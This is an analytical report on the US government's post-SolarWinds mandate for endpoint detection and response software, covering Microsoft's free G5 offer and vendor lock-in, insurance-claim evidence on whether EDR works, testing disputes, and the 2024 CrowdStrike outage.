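An agency can keep its antivirus software when it adds EDR, but it should normally run only one EDR product. The University of British Columbia's staff guidance, *Endpoint Detection & Respose (Anti-Virus)*, strongly discourages running several because they can conflict and slow the computer. An agency that chooses one EDR seller therefore usually turns away the others.

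The product category got its name from an analyst at Gartner, the research firm whose forecasts had shaped Year 2000 spending. Chuvakin (2013) chose "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" after many conversations with sellers, customers and other analysts, and listed CrowdStrike and Carbon Black among his examples. By 2015 the industry had shortened the name to EDR. None of this was improper, but a government that orders agencies to adopt a named product category is choosing from categories the market has already defined.

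### From the SolarWinds breach to the order

The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service breached SolarWinds, a Texas company, as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Many agencies used the company's Orion software to manage their networks. The hackers hid malicious code in Orion updates, which the agencies then installed. A list of known malicious files would have been little help in detecting the code, since it was new and came from a trusted supplier.

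In March 2021, while officials were still investigating the SolarWinds breach, Microsoft reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email servers. The White House later attributed that campaign to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. GAO found that investigators could collect only limited evidence about the two incidents because some agencies had preserved much less data than others. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software keeps this kind of record, and GAO had no financial interest in its sale.

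Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed on May 12, 2021, required civilian agencies to "deploy an Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) initiative" (Federal Register, 2021). It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian networks, 30 days to recommend ways to do this. The White House budget office then had 90 days to issue requirements. The order did not require CISA to assess whether EDR was the best use of the money. Another section required agencies to keep better logs of activity on their systems.

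The budget office issued its requirements on October 8, 2021, in memorandum M-22-01. Young (2021), in *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems*, set most of the tasks for CISA rather than for the agencies that had to install the software:

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (January 6, 2022) | Agencies | Give CISA access to the EDR tools they already had, or discuss future options with it |
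| 90 days | CISA | Develop a way to monitor whether EDR tools were working |
| 90 days | CISA, with the council of agency technology chiefs | Recommend ways to speed up adoption |
| 90 days | CISA, with the council | Publish a technical design and a scale for rating agencies' progress |
| 120 days (February 5, 2022) | Agencies, with CISA | Find the gaps in their existing EDR coverage |
| 180 days (April 6, 2022) | CISA, with the council | Write a playbook of best practices for deployment |

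All of these tasks concern installing EDR, sharing access to it or planning for it. The memorandum set no targets for reducing breaches, catching intruders sooner or losing less data. Young wrote that EDR gave agencies the visibility they needed against advanced attacks, but she cited no study of how much it helped. She also did not estimate its cost, though she told agencies to make sure they had enough money to maintain the tool "through its lifespan".

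The task on monitoring performance came closest to measuring outcomes. Young wanted a process to help agencies make sure their tools would "detect and respond to common threats". CISA included one in its playbook, which it published on December 12, 2022, eight months after the playbook was due and eleven months after the process was due. According to GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023), CISA planned to monitor the tools' health and how many devices they covered, but neither measure shows whether a tool detects intruders.

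The budget office's first numerical target, also from December 2022, required agencies to report EDR installed on at least 80 percent of government-issued equipment.

The memorandum did not favor any brand, and sellers competed to explain it. Gann (2022) advised agencies on the EDR requirement in *White House Executive Order*, the fourth in a series of posts for Trellix, which sells EDR. The memorandum also did not apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Biden's order had separately told the director of the National Security Agency to recommend ways to improve detection on their systems, including EDR. So the memorandum cannot explain why the Defense Department later bought Microsoft's tools.

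### How the government bought it

Civilian agencies could get EDR through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a program the Department of Homeland Security started in 2012 to help agencies monitor their networks. Private companies called integrators install and configure the tools, which send data to a dashboard at each agency. The agency dashboards then send data to a federal dashboard at CISA. Agencies get lower prices by buying as a group, but they may use tools from outside the program that meet the requirements.

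GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) puts the program's estimated cost through 2031 at about $10 billion, only part of which is for EDR. In 2021 Congress gave CISA $650 million in pandemic relief money for cybersecurity, and CISA set aside $257 million of it to help agencies with the monitoring program and EDR. The president's budget request for 2023 included another $425 million for the program, including $73 million to expand EDR.

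The department pays for the first installation, and the agency then pays to run and maintain the tools. Of the 23 civilian agencies that GAO surveyed, 13 had trouble with these rising costs. Some license renewals did not line up with the government's budget year, and some agencies' budget staff did not understand the technical details of the tools. The arrangement serves a public purpose by helping agencies that could not afford the initial cost, but it also means that they get the tools before they have found the money to run and maintain them.

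The memorandum was supposed to give CISA access to agencies' EDR tools, but by March 2025 CISA had full access at five of the 23 agencies and partial access at another five. It had no authority to force the rest to cooperate. MeriTalk reported that an executive order in January 2025 directed CISA to develop the technical means to get the data.

### The flaw in Microsoft's login software

Many of the SolarWinds victims kept their email and documents in Microsoft's cloud, and the attackers reached some of them through a weakness in a Microsoft product. According to a June 2024 ProPublica article, Microsoft engineer Andrew Harris had reported the weakness years earlier. While investigating a break-in at another company in 2016, he began looking at the product, which let employees log in once and then use almost every program they needed. He found that an intruder who took over the server running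 it could copy a secret key and forge login tokens. The cloud would then accept the intruder as a legitimate user, and the usual logs would show little sign of a break-in.

Harris proposed that customers turn off the single login until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By his account, a product manager objected that this would inconvenience the federal government and could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon cloud contract. In 2017, the security company CyberArk published an accurate warning about the same weakness, although it also recommended its own product as protection.

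Harris left in August 2020 and now works for CrowdStrike, a competitor, so he has a reason to be hard on Microsoft. But Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings, and three people who had worked with Harris remembered his complaints. The company said that several reviews had supported its decision and that the decision matched the industry's view at the time. CyberArk's researchers gave some support to this account, recalling that other experts had also dismissed the problem.

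Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He said they had used forged logins in only 15 percent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified. When Senator Marco Rubio asked what the company had done about the weakness that allowed the forgeries, Smith listed steps customers could have taken, including buying Microsoft's Defender and Intune products. Microsoft later developed an efficient way to detect the aftermath of such an attack but sold it as part of a paid add-on.

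EDR might have flagged an intruder stealing the key from an agency's own server, but software on the agency's computers would not have seen a forged login to a cloud service from a computer outside the agency. The breach was good evidence that agencies needed to see more of what happened on their networks, but weaker evidence that EDR in particular would have protected them.

### Microsoft's White House Offer

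Microsoft sold the government its office software in tiers. Many federal employees had a G3 license, but the most advanced security tools came only with the G5, whose retail price was nearly 60 percent higher. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whether security was "a profit center" for the company. Smith replied that everything the company did, apart from its philanthropy, was "designed to generate a return".

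Microsoft then offered federal customers a free one-year trial of Advanced Audit, a tool for detecting and investigating attacks, but fewer agencies used it than the company had hoped. Steve Faehl, who led security for Microsoft's federal business, called this a "lesson learned".

The larger offer that followed began when Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, called Smith around May 2021, according to ProPublica's main investigation of the deal, also published in 2024. She asked for an initiative that Biden could announce at a summit with technology executives in August. The administration wanted Microsoft to include the advanced tools in the licenses agencies already had. An executive told ProPublica that the company would not consider giving the tools away permanently, so Smith's team proposed a free trial.

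On August 25, 2021, Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services to help federal, state and local governments improve their security (White House, 2021). *Microsoft commits $150 million to modernizing government cyber infrastructure*, in American City & County, reported that $50 million of this was for moving federal agencies from old equipment to the cloud. Microsoft staff called the plan the White House Offer. Agencies could get the security tools in Microsoft's G5 license free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them.

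The consultants solved the problem that had held back the earlier trial. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesman, explained that customers won't necessarily use a free product, because installing it and retraining staff is hard work. Under one proposal, the consultants would have desks, phones and network access inside the agencies, where they would set up the tools and train employees. A Microsoft representative told officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs that the company was "working in conjunction with the White House".

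Microsoft had been trying for years to sell the G5, but officials disliked the price and already had similar tools from other companies. Former salespeople told ProPublica that the aim was to have customers paying when the trial ended. A vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would pay. The company also hoped that agencies would use more of Azure, its cloud service, which charges customers by how much storage and computing they use.

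According to the former salespeople, every part of the Defense Department that accepted the offer, including all the military services, moved to the G5 and began paying for it when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. Microsoft's staff also advised agencies to drop other companies' products, saying the G5 had made them redundant, and called this the "take-out" strategy. Sondhi said one upgrade could replace the products of half a dozen companies or more. Executives at the security companies Trellix and Proofpoint said their companies had lost federal business.

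The advice to drop rival products may have been sound. An agency that had paid for the G5 would usually waste money by buying a second set of similar tools, and it could not easily run two EDR products at once. But the company that gave the advice gained from it, and the advice followed from the agencies' decision to accept the trial without a competition.

ProPublica based much of this account on eight former Microsoft employees, most of them anonymous. Sondhi now works for Trellix. Microsoft confirmed the free year and the consultants but denied the motive the salespeople described.

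### What Microsoft and the White House said

Faehl said that Microsoft's only goal had been to support an urgent request from the administration while foreign hackers were attacking agencies. He said the agencies were free to use other vendors and that nothing guaranteed they would pay when the trial ended. He blamed the G5's slow sales on customers who had believed they were already secure until the SolarWinds attack proved them wrong. He also argued that one set of tools closes gaps that a patchwork of products leaves open. He said agencies kept the upgrades because they worked well, and that competitors should ask why their own products did not.

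A White House official told ProPublica that Microsoft's offer was a voluntary commitment for which "Microsoft alone was responsible", and that each agency had decided for itself whether to accept. This account is hard to reconcile with Neuberger's request, or with the fact sheet that announced the pledge as part of an ambitious initiative. The official added that the White House was concerned about relying too much on any one seller.

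Microsoft at first said the White House had reviewed the deal for antitrust problems and found it proper. Tim Wu, who advised Biden on competition policy, denied this. He recalled a short, informal call in which Smith said Microsoft's lawyers were "overly paranoid" and he wanted to calm them down. Wu said he had made clear that the White House could not approve anything on antitrust, which is a matter for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. He added that Neuberger had pushed him to take the call and that Smith had not explained how the offer would affect competition. After ProPublica asked about Wu's account, Microsoft withdrew its first statement. A spokesperson said Faehl had been misinformed and the company had never asked for formal approval.

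The deal's legality is uncertain. Federal law has long restricted gifts of services to the government, but in 1947 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) allowed them if the donor agreed in writing and in advance not to be paid. Microsoft used such agreements for the consultants. According to a 2025 ProPublica follow-up, it gave away the software as a "100% discount" on existing contracts. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, thought the free products might be illegal gratuities but knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Christopher Sagers, a professor of antitrust law, thought the offer might have illegally excluded competitors.

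The Federal Trade Commission opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covers how the company packages Office with security and cloud products, according to ProPublica. The investigation continued under the Trump administration. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the questions in one of the commission's demands for information concerned software licensing. The commission was still gathering information in mid-2026, according to Network World's *FTC broadens Microsoft probe to cloud, AI, and software bundling* (2026).

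### Why a free year can be expensive

The agencies that accepted the trial risked lock-in, where a buyer stays with a supplier because switching has become too costly. This can happen even if every official tries to save money.

An agency with 10,000 employees pays several companies a total of $1.6 million a year for security tools. A large software company offers an upgrade that does the same job for $2.4 million a year. Switching in either direction costs a one-time $3 million for installation, retraining and a new round of bidding. Over a three-year contract, the upgrade would cost $10.2 million and the old tools $4.8 million, so the agency refuses the upgrade.

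The company then offers the upgrade free for a year and sends consultants who do the $3 million of work at no charge. The agency accepts and cancels its old contracts. When the year ends, the comparison for the next three years looks like this:

| | Keep the upgrade | Return to the old tools |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for three years | $7.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Cost of switching | $0 | $3 million |
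| Total | $7.2 million | $7.8 million |

Renewing is now the cheaper choice, and an official who recommends it is doing the job properly. But the agency would have spent less if it had never accepted the trial. It saved $1.6 million in the free year and then pays $2.4 million more than before over the next three years, a net loss of $0.8 million. Each further three-year renewal at the same price costs another $2.4 million compared with the old tools.

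The seller can also raise its price. For a contract of a given length, the most it can charge before the customer gains by leaving is

rival's annual price + (switching cost ÷ years in the contract).

In the example, this is $1.6 million plus $1 million, or $2.6 million a year. A rival could pay the switching cost itself, but to recover the money within three years it would have to charge the same $2.6 million a year, more than the agency already pays. Large sellers can afford to cover a customer's switching cost more easily than small ones.

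The example assumes that both sets of tools protect the agency equally well. If the upgrade prevented an extra $1 million of harm a year, it would be worth its higher price, and the agency would have benefited from the free trial. An agency could learn whether the upgrade protects it better only by comparing the products before it canceled the old ones.

Lock-in affected later purchases too. In 2024 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs computer systems for the Defense Department, placed a $5.2 million order with Microsoft without considering other sellers. It explained that switching would mean "additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts". Tillipman, the procurement scholar, told ProPublica that free services let the government bypass competition and tie itself to a seller for future purchases. She suggested restricting free information technology services. AI companies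 have since made similar offers at a dollar or less.

### How much of this was vendor capture

The EDR mandate probably was not vendor capture. Foreign intelligence services had been inside federal networks, and GAO, which had no product to sell, found that agencies lacked the records to investigate. Officials at CISA and the budget office had good reasons to want such records, and they let each agency choose the brand. Like the Year 2000 program, the order failed to require officials to compare the cost of the remedy with that of the alternatives, but officials can make that mistake without vendors' influence.

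The choice of Microsoft's tools comes much closer to vendor capture. Microsoft supplied the consultants who installed its product, and it advised agencies to remove rival products. Agencies had declined the G5 for years before the offer, which is fairly good evidence that the offer changed what they bought. As Faehl says, SolarWinds had also made them more worried, and that could explain some of the change. But the first free trial, which also came after SolarWinds, attracted few users. That trial covered only one tool, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the consultants made a real difference.

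Vendor capture can occur even when officials ask for help, as they did here. Neuberger wanted the tools added permanently to agencies' existing licenses at no extra cost. Microsoft instead offered a trial that led to a more expensive license, and the administration accepted it. The Department of Homeland Security had also invited companies to tell it how to do its business before it hired Boeing for the border. In both cases the seller set the terms, although officials acted openly and in good faith.

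The best defense of the agencies is that Microsoft's tools may have been the right choice. John Sherman, then the Defense Department's chief information officer, said the department had no preference for Microsoft, "but we knew it worked." A spokesperson said the department had tested products from several companies. If Microsoft's tools won a fair comparison, the purchase was not vendor capture. The department declined to tell ProPublica which other companies it had evaluated, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison was fair.

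Even a good product can create a risk if too many agencies depend on it. In May 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt criticized the Defense Department for relying even more on Microsoft instead of using several sellers. The year before, Chinese hackers had exploited Microsoft's security failures to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which Biden's 2021 order had created, blamed the company for a series of avoidable errors. The order required the board to include people from security or software companies, but they did not prevent it from criticizing the largest seller in their field.

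In June 2024 Microsoft offered rural hospitals the private-sector equivalent of the G5 free for a year. It said the White House had again requested the offer. The next administration was more open to gifts of this kind. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described suppliers that would give their products to the government and so avoid the usual process of becoming a vendor. He said such a donor would not have to "sign the conflict form" because it would not be working for the government.

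## Evidence on whether endpoint security software works

After the 2021 order, federal officials tracked how many computers had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. They did much less to find out whether the software reduced the damage from attacks. Outside researchers have studied that question, mostly with insurance records, but many of them work for companies with an interest in the answer.

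### Counting installations

The government relied mainly on a measure of how widely agencies had installed endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. By August 2023, 16 of 23 large civilian agencies reported EDR on at least 80 percent of their devices, according to GAO. In June 2026, Matt House, who manages the federal program that helps agencies buy and install monitoring tools, said the program had "completed all of our efforts to support agencies deploying EDR capabilities", MeriTalk reported. He was speaking at a conference named for Axonius, a security company. His statement was about the program's own work and did not establish how many devices had the software or whether anyone was using it well.

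An outcome measure counts harm, such as breaches, stolen records or money lost. An agency can install EDR on every computer without reducing any of these. If the alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads, an intruder can stay on the network for months.

Coverage figures are also accurate only if the agency knows what devices it owns. An agency with EDR on 8,000 of the 10,000 devices on its list reports 80 percent. If the list leaves out another 2,500 devices without EDR, the true figure is 64 percent, and the unlisted devices are probably the worst maintained. In GAO's 2025 audit of the monitoring program, 16 of 23 agencies reported problems with their hardware inventories, such as devices listed twice.

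The same audit concluded that the program had reduced agencies' exposure to attack. GAO based this largely on the delivery of the tools and on the views of agency officials, 22 of 23 of whom said the program helped with this. These officials know their networks, so their views are some evidence. But the program had paid for the first installation of their tools, and they were rating the whole program, including its device lists and dashboards. Their answers can't show how many break-ins EDR prevented.

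Agencies reported 30,659 security incidents in fiscal year 2022, but that number is hard to interpret because good detection software raises it. Suppose an agency suffers 100 break-ins and notices 40. The next year, with EDR, it suffers 80 and notices 64. Its reported incidents rise by 60 percent even though break-ins fall by 20 percent.

Agencies also made much faster progress on EDR than on activity logging, which the 2021 order had required too. By August 2023, only three of the 23 agencies had reached the logging level due that month, and 17 were at the lowest level, which the budget office labeled "not effective". The logging rule was stricter, since an agency that had met 98 percent of the basic requirements still counted as having met none. But officials at 17 agencies also blamed a shortage of money or staff, and one agency estimated it would need more than nine years without extra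 funding.

### What insurance claims show

Insurers and brokers know which clients filed a claim after an attack, so their records come closer to measuring outcomes than the government's figures do. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, that compared how organizations defended themselves with what later happened to them.

The strongest predictor of an incident was an organization's attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach and try to break into. Part of it grows with size, because a company with more customers and websites has more to attack. Hardening, which means closing unused connections and enforcing safe settings, can reduce the rest. The next strongest predictor was how quickly an organization installed patches, the repairs software makers issue for known flaws. In one insurer's data, customers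 with a single unpatched critical flaw were 33 percent more likely to file a claim.

Woods and Seymour concluded that endpoint detection and response (EDR) software makes an incident less likely, but only moderately. They found no evidence to support mandating specific security measures and thought that how well an organization runs a measure matters more than whether it has it.

EDR ranked modestly partly because there was little research on it. Researchers often scan networks from the outside, which reveals an unpatched web server but not the software on employees' laptops. One survey did link a package of six easy precautions, including EDR, to a fall from 80 to 42 percent in the share of firms reporting an attack, but it did not report how much of the fall was due to EDR.

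Woods works at the University of Edinburgh. Seymour was at Coalition, a cyber insurer, when the two presented the research to insurance regulators in May 2024. Coalition monitors its customers' systems and alerts them to weaknesses, so a ranking led by exposed systems and slow patching suits its business. The review also used Coalition's claims data, although the published paper declares no conflict of interest. Woods and Seymour argue that the ranking is credible because industry studies favored routine maintenance, which is hard to sell. That is a good reply to the suspicion that software makers shaped the result, but a weaker reply to the same suspicion about an insurer that advertises monitoring.

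The presentation *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024) describes another problem with claims data, which is that insurers act on what they learn from it. Suppose an insurer notices that firms without EDR file more claims and refuses to cover any of them unless their other defenses are excellent. The firms without EDR that it still insures will then be unusually safe, and the next study of its claims will show that EDR makes no difference.

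The largest insurance brokers have studied EDR more directly. For *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, it divided the chance of a claim among firms without the measure by the chance among firms with it. The ratio for EDR was 2.23, so if 2 percent of firms with EDR filed a claim, 4.46 percent of firms without it would have.

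| Measure | Ratio | Firms that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on administrator rights on each device | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, an early form of EDR | 2.23 | 82% |
| Security monitoring center with set alert levels | 2.19 | 88% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 1.76 | 89% |

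Hardening's large lead depends on the 4 percent of firms that did not have it. A firm that lacks a measure that nearly all the others have is probably careless in other ways too. The analysts considered each measure separately, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from hardening and how much from firms' other habits.

Another of their results shows that such a ratio can be misleading. Firms that required a second login step for all administrators had a ratio of 0.85, meaning that they filed claims slightly more often than firms that did not. An extra login step does not attract attackers, so chance or some other difference between the firms could have produced the figure. Marsh McLennan treated it as no discernible effect.

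Marsh McLennan updated the research in 2025. The press release on its website, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), ranks hardening first and EDR second. The copy it distributed through the newswire Business Wire ranks EDR first and omits hardening, so its readers would think that the most useful measure was a product rather than a way of configuring systems.

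By then 91 percent of the firms had endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), so the analysts looked at how thoroughly firms used it. Each 25 percent increase in the share of laptops and workstations covered was associated with a 10 percent lower chance of a breach. If that pattern held from no coverage to full coverage, and EDR caused the whole reduction, the software would cut the risk by about a third. EDR also seemed to work best in blocking mode, which stops suspicious activity instead of only reporting it, according to Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*.

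The 2025 research also found that firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal mostly helps after an intruder has got in, and Marsh McLennan explained the result by saying that planning encourages other good habits. That is plausible, but firms with good habits may also be more likely to plan. Firms that install EDR on every laptop may likewise have had better habits to begin with.

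Marsh McLennan arranges cyber insurance and advises clients on it, so it gains when companies take insurers' required security measures seriously. EDR was already one of those measures, and the firm's analysts reported that hardening outperformed it, which suggests that they were not simply defending the insurers' list. Marsh McLennan staff have also presented the findings at an event that CrowdStrike, a large EDR seller, hosted and advertised as *Five Best Practices to Stay Insurable and Reduce Cyber Risk*.

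For *Using Threat Intelligence to Assess the Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls*, the insurer Canopius collected 20,812 observations of attackers' techniques from 2019 to 2023 and judged which common defenses protect against each technique. By its count, EDR covered 28 percent of the observed techniques in 2019, 10 percent in 2021, 21 percent in 2022 and 13 percent in 2023.

EDR could still stop most attacks despite these low figures, because an attack uses several techniques and catching one of them may be enough. The analysts thought attackers were changing their methods to get around the defenses that insurers required. That may be true, but EDR's share doubled between 2021 and 2022, so its figures alone do not show a steady decline.

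### Where a 97.5 percent difference can come from

The most impressive figure comes from Sophos, which sells managed detection and response, a service in which outside analysts watch a customer's computers around the clock and deal with intruders. Sophos calls itself the largest company specializing in the service, with more than 28,000 customers. Its *Quantifying ROI* (2025) reported that organizations using such services made cyber insurance claims 97.5 percent lower than organizations with only basic endpoint protection did.

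Sophos hired the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey organizations with 50 to 3,000 employees. The results cover 282 insurance claims by 232 organizations, which used security products from many different companies. The median claim was $75,000 for organizations using managed services, $500,000 for those running endpoint detection and response (EDR) or a broader version of it themselves, and $3 million for those with basic protection. The median for managed services was therefore 97.5 percent lower than the median for basic protection.

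Sophos' *Optimize Your Cyber Insurance Position* uses the figure to advertise the company's managed service alongside insurance plans available only to its customers. Vanson Bourne's *The impact of cybersecurity products and services on cyber insurance claims* (2025) reports that Sophos also used the research to engage the insurance industry.

The managed services may well have reduced the damage. But the same gap could appear if they had no effect at all, because of confounding, which happens when the groups in a comparison differ in some other way that affects the result. One possibility is the size of the firms. Suppose an attack costs a small firm $75,000 and a large one $3 million, whatever protection they have. Small firms often can't staff their own security team, so suppose that more of them buy the managed service:

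| | Managed service | Basic protection |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, claiming $75,000 each | 40 | 21 |
| Large firms, claiming $3 million each | 20 | 42 |
| Median claim | $75,000 | $3 million |

The median losses differ by 97.5 percent between the two groups, although firms of the same size lose the same amount in either group. Researchers can find this out by comparing the groups separately for small and large firms.

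Sophos's researchers also checked every finding with statistical models that accounted for industry, size, type of insurance and overall level of security, according to Sally Adam, who wrote up the study for the company. So size alone probably does not explain the gap. But the published 97.5 percent is the unadjusted difference between the medians, and the models could correct only for things the survey had measured.

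A firm's budget, and the care it takes, are harder to measure. A company that can afford round-the-clock monitoring can usually also afford tested backups and enough staff to recover quickly. The numbers in the table above would illustrate the same problem if "small firms" were replaced with "firms with good backups." In a real example, Woods and Seymour found that organizations that required a second login step paid the ransom in 69 percent of ransomware attacks, compared with 81 percent for those that did not. A login step does nothing to restore locked files, so they suggest that the organizations that had adopted it were better run in general.

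Everyone in the Sophos study had also filed a claim, and this selection can distort the comparison even if the firms are alike. Suppose two equal groups each suffer 40 small break-ins costing $75,000 and 30 large ones costing $3 million. Customers of the managed service learn of every break-in and claim for all 70. Firms with basic protection notice all the large ones but only 10 of the small ones, so they file 40 claims. The median claim is $75,000 in the first group and $3 million in the second, although both groups suffered the same losses and the managed service's customers claimed slightly more in total, $93 million against $90.75 million.

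Selection could also hide a real benefit. If a good service stops most attacks before they cause a loss, its customers file claims only for the worst attacks, and their median claim looks high. A study that looks only at claims cannot measure how many attacks a product prevented.

The results for organizations that ran EDR themselves were mixed. Their median claim was a sixth of the median for firms with basic protection, and 27 percent recovered fully within a week, compared with 18 percent of those firms. But when Sophos's researchers modeled recovery from a major ransomware attack, EDR users took 55 days, firms with basic protection took 40, and users of managed services took three. Adam suggests that some EDR users lack the staff or skill to use the tools, and that some try to handle an attack alone and call in experts too late. That conclusion helps to sell managed services, but it also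 fits Marsh McLennan's finding that results depend on how well firms use EDR, and the trouble many organizations have keeping up with its alerts.

### A study that could separate the causes

The government could have avoided most of these problems by drawing lots to decide which of several hundred offices without EDR got it first. Careful and careless offices, large and small, would then have been spread about evenly between the early and late groups. Since agencies took years to install EDR anyway, the lottery need not have slowed the program.

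A study comparing offices with and without EDR should measure more than break-ins, because they are rare. If EDR cut an office's yearly chance of a break-in from 5 percent to 3 percent, researchers would need about 1,500 offices in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. They could learn something much sooner by having the same red team attack both groups. If the testers got in and stayed unnoticed in 60 percent of the offices without EDR and 30 percent of those with it, about 40 offices in each group would be enough. This would measure detection rather than losses, so the researchers should also keep counting actual break-ins and their costs for several years.

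A third group should get the same money for hardening and faster patching, because officials need to know whether EDR is a better purchase than the alternatives. The researchers would also have to look for intruders equally hard in every group, or the offices with EDR would seem to have more break-ins because they detected more of them. They should count every office that was assigned EDR, including any that never finished installing it, because leaving those out would bring back the bias toward well-run offices.

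### CrowdStrike, NSS Labs and the right to publish a test

Buyers who cannot run their own tests depend on independent ones, which sellers have sometimes disputed. In early 2017 NSS Labs, a company that tested security products, was preparing to publish a comparison that included CrowdStrike's Falcon, a leading EDR product. According to an opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, NSS Labs had already tested Falcon privately for CrowdStrike, which had objected to the methods.

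CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on February 10 to stop it from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon software. On February 13 the court refused to block publication, and NSS Labs published the results the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results*. SearchSecurity reported that NSS Labs gave Falcon a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike said that the testing was incomplete and that NSS Labs had obtained the software illegally.

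In September 2018 NSS Labs filed an antitrust suit against the security companies CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET and an industry group that sets testing standards. It alleged that the vendors used license terms to keep it from buying their products for public tests. It also objected to a draft standard that, by its account, would require testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test their products. SearchSecurity reported that NSS Labs compared this to handing out the answers before an exam. Similar rehearsals had spoiled the government's first tests of radiation monitors.

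CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. NSS Labs retracted its results for Falcon, called them inaccurate and apologized, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). In December NSS Labs (2019) dropped its antitrust suit but reserved the right to refile it.

The retraction supports CrowdStrike's complaint that the test was poor. But a testing company sued by a much larger firm also has reason to settle, and the settlement terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how far the results were wrong. The allegation about license terms never reached a verdict, but it matters to buyers even if that test was poor, because a seller that can forbid testing can prevent good tests as well as bad ones.

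### What MITRE's evaluations score

The best-known public tests of EDR now come from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. MITRE's staff imitate the methods of known hacking groups, step by step, on a test network where the seller has installed its product. They record which steps the product detected and how precisely it described them. They do not rank the products or give an overall score.

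A high detection count does not measure outcomes either. Software that raised an alert every time a program started would detect nearly every step of an attack but be useless, because nobody could find the real attack among the alerts. MITRE only began counting false alarms in its 2024 round. Its results also do not show whether a small, busy security team would notice the right alert and act on it in time.

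Sellers nevertheless advertise their results as scores. Palo Alto Networks claimed 100 percent detection in two successive rounds, with no delays or changes to its settings. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told SecurityWeek that a seller claiming 100 percent has probably shown only the flattering results, used settings no real customer would, or treated a learning exercise as a contest.

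Techzine counted 30 companies in the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks left before the 2025 round, while CrowdStrike and Sophos stayed. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, explained that Microsoft wanted to put its resources into new products and its own security program. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons. Charles Clancy of MITRE agreed that taking part requires a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*.

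Those may be the real reasons, since preparing for a round takes engineers away from other projects. But a company that already advertises a perfect result has little to gain from another round and could do worse. Whatever the reason, agencies that had adopted Microsoft's security tools after its free offer had no 2025 MITRE result to compare with those of rival products.

### The July 2024 outage

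EDR can also cause harm. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty Falcon update to customers' Windows computers. EDR needs deep access to a computer to monitor everything on it, so the fault crashed the whole machine instead of one program. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not restart, and staff had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and the Social Security Administration closed its local offices for the day.

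Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers included many large organizations that other people depend on.

The estimates of the cost come from companies with various interests, and they measure different things:

| Source | Its interest | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Sells insurance against computer outages | $5.4 billion | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, without Microsoft |
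| CyberCube | Sells risk models to insurers | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured losses worldwide |
| Delta Air Lines | Sought compensation from CrowdStrike | $500 million | Its own losses |

Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of the losses it had counted, about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, which is within CyberCube's range. No estimate in the table covers small businesses without insurance or the time lost by stranded passengers and patients. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which blamed Delta's own systems for the airline's slow recovery, so Delta's figure is a claim in a dispute.

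Most studies of EDR do not count harm from outages caused by the security product itself. The Sophos survey, conducted in late 2024, covered claims from the previous twelve months, including July, but left out those caused by a security vendor's outage. This makes sense in a study of how well products limit attacks, but a buyer also needs to know what an outage might cost. An insurer that compared total claims from attacks and outages would give a fairer picture.

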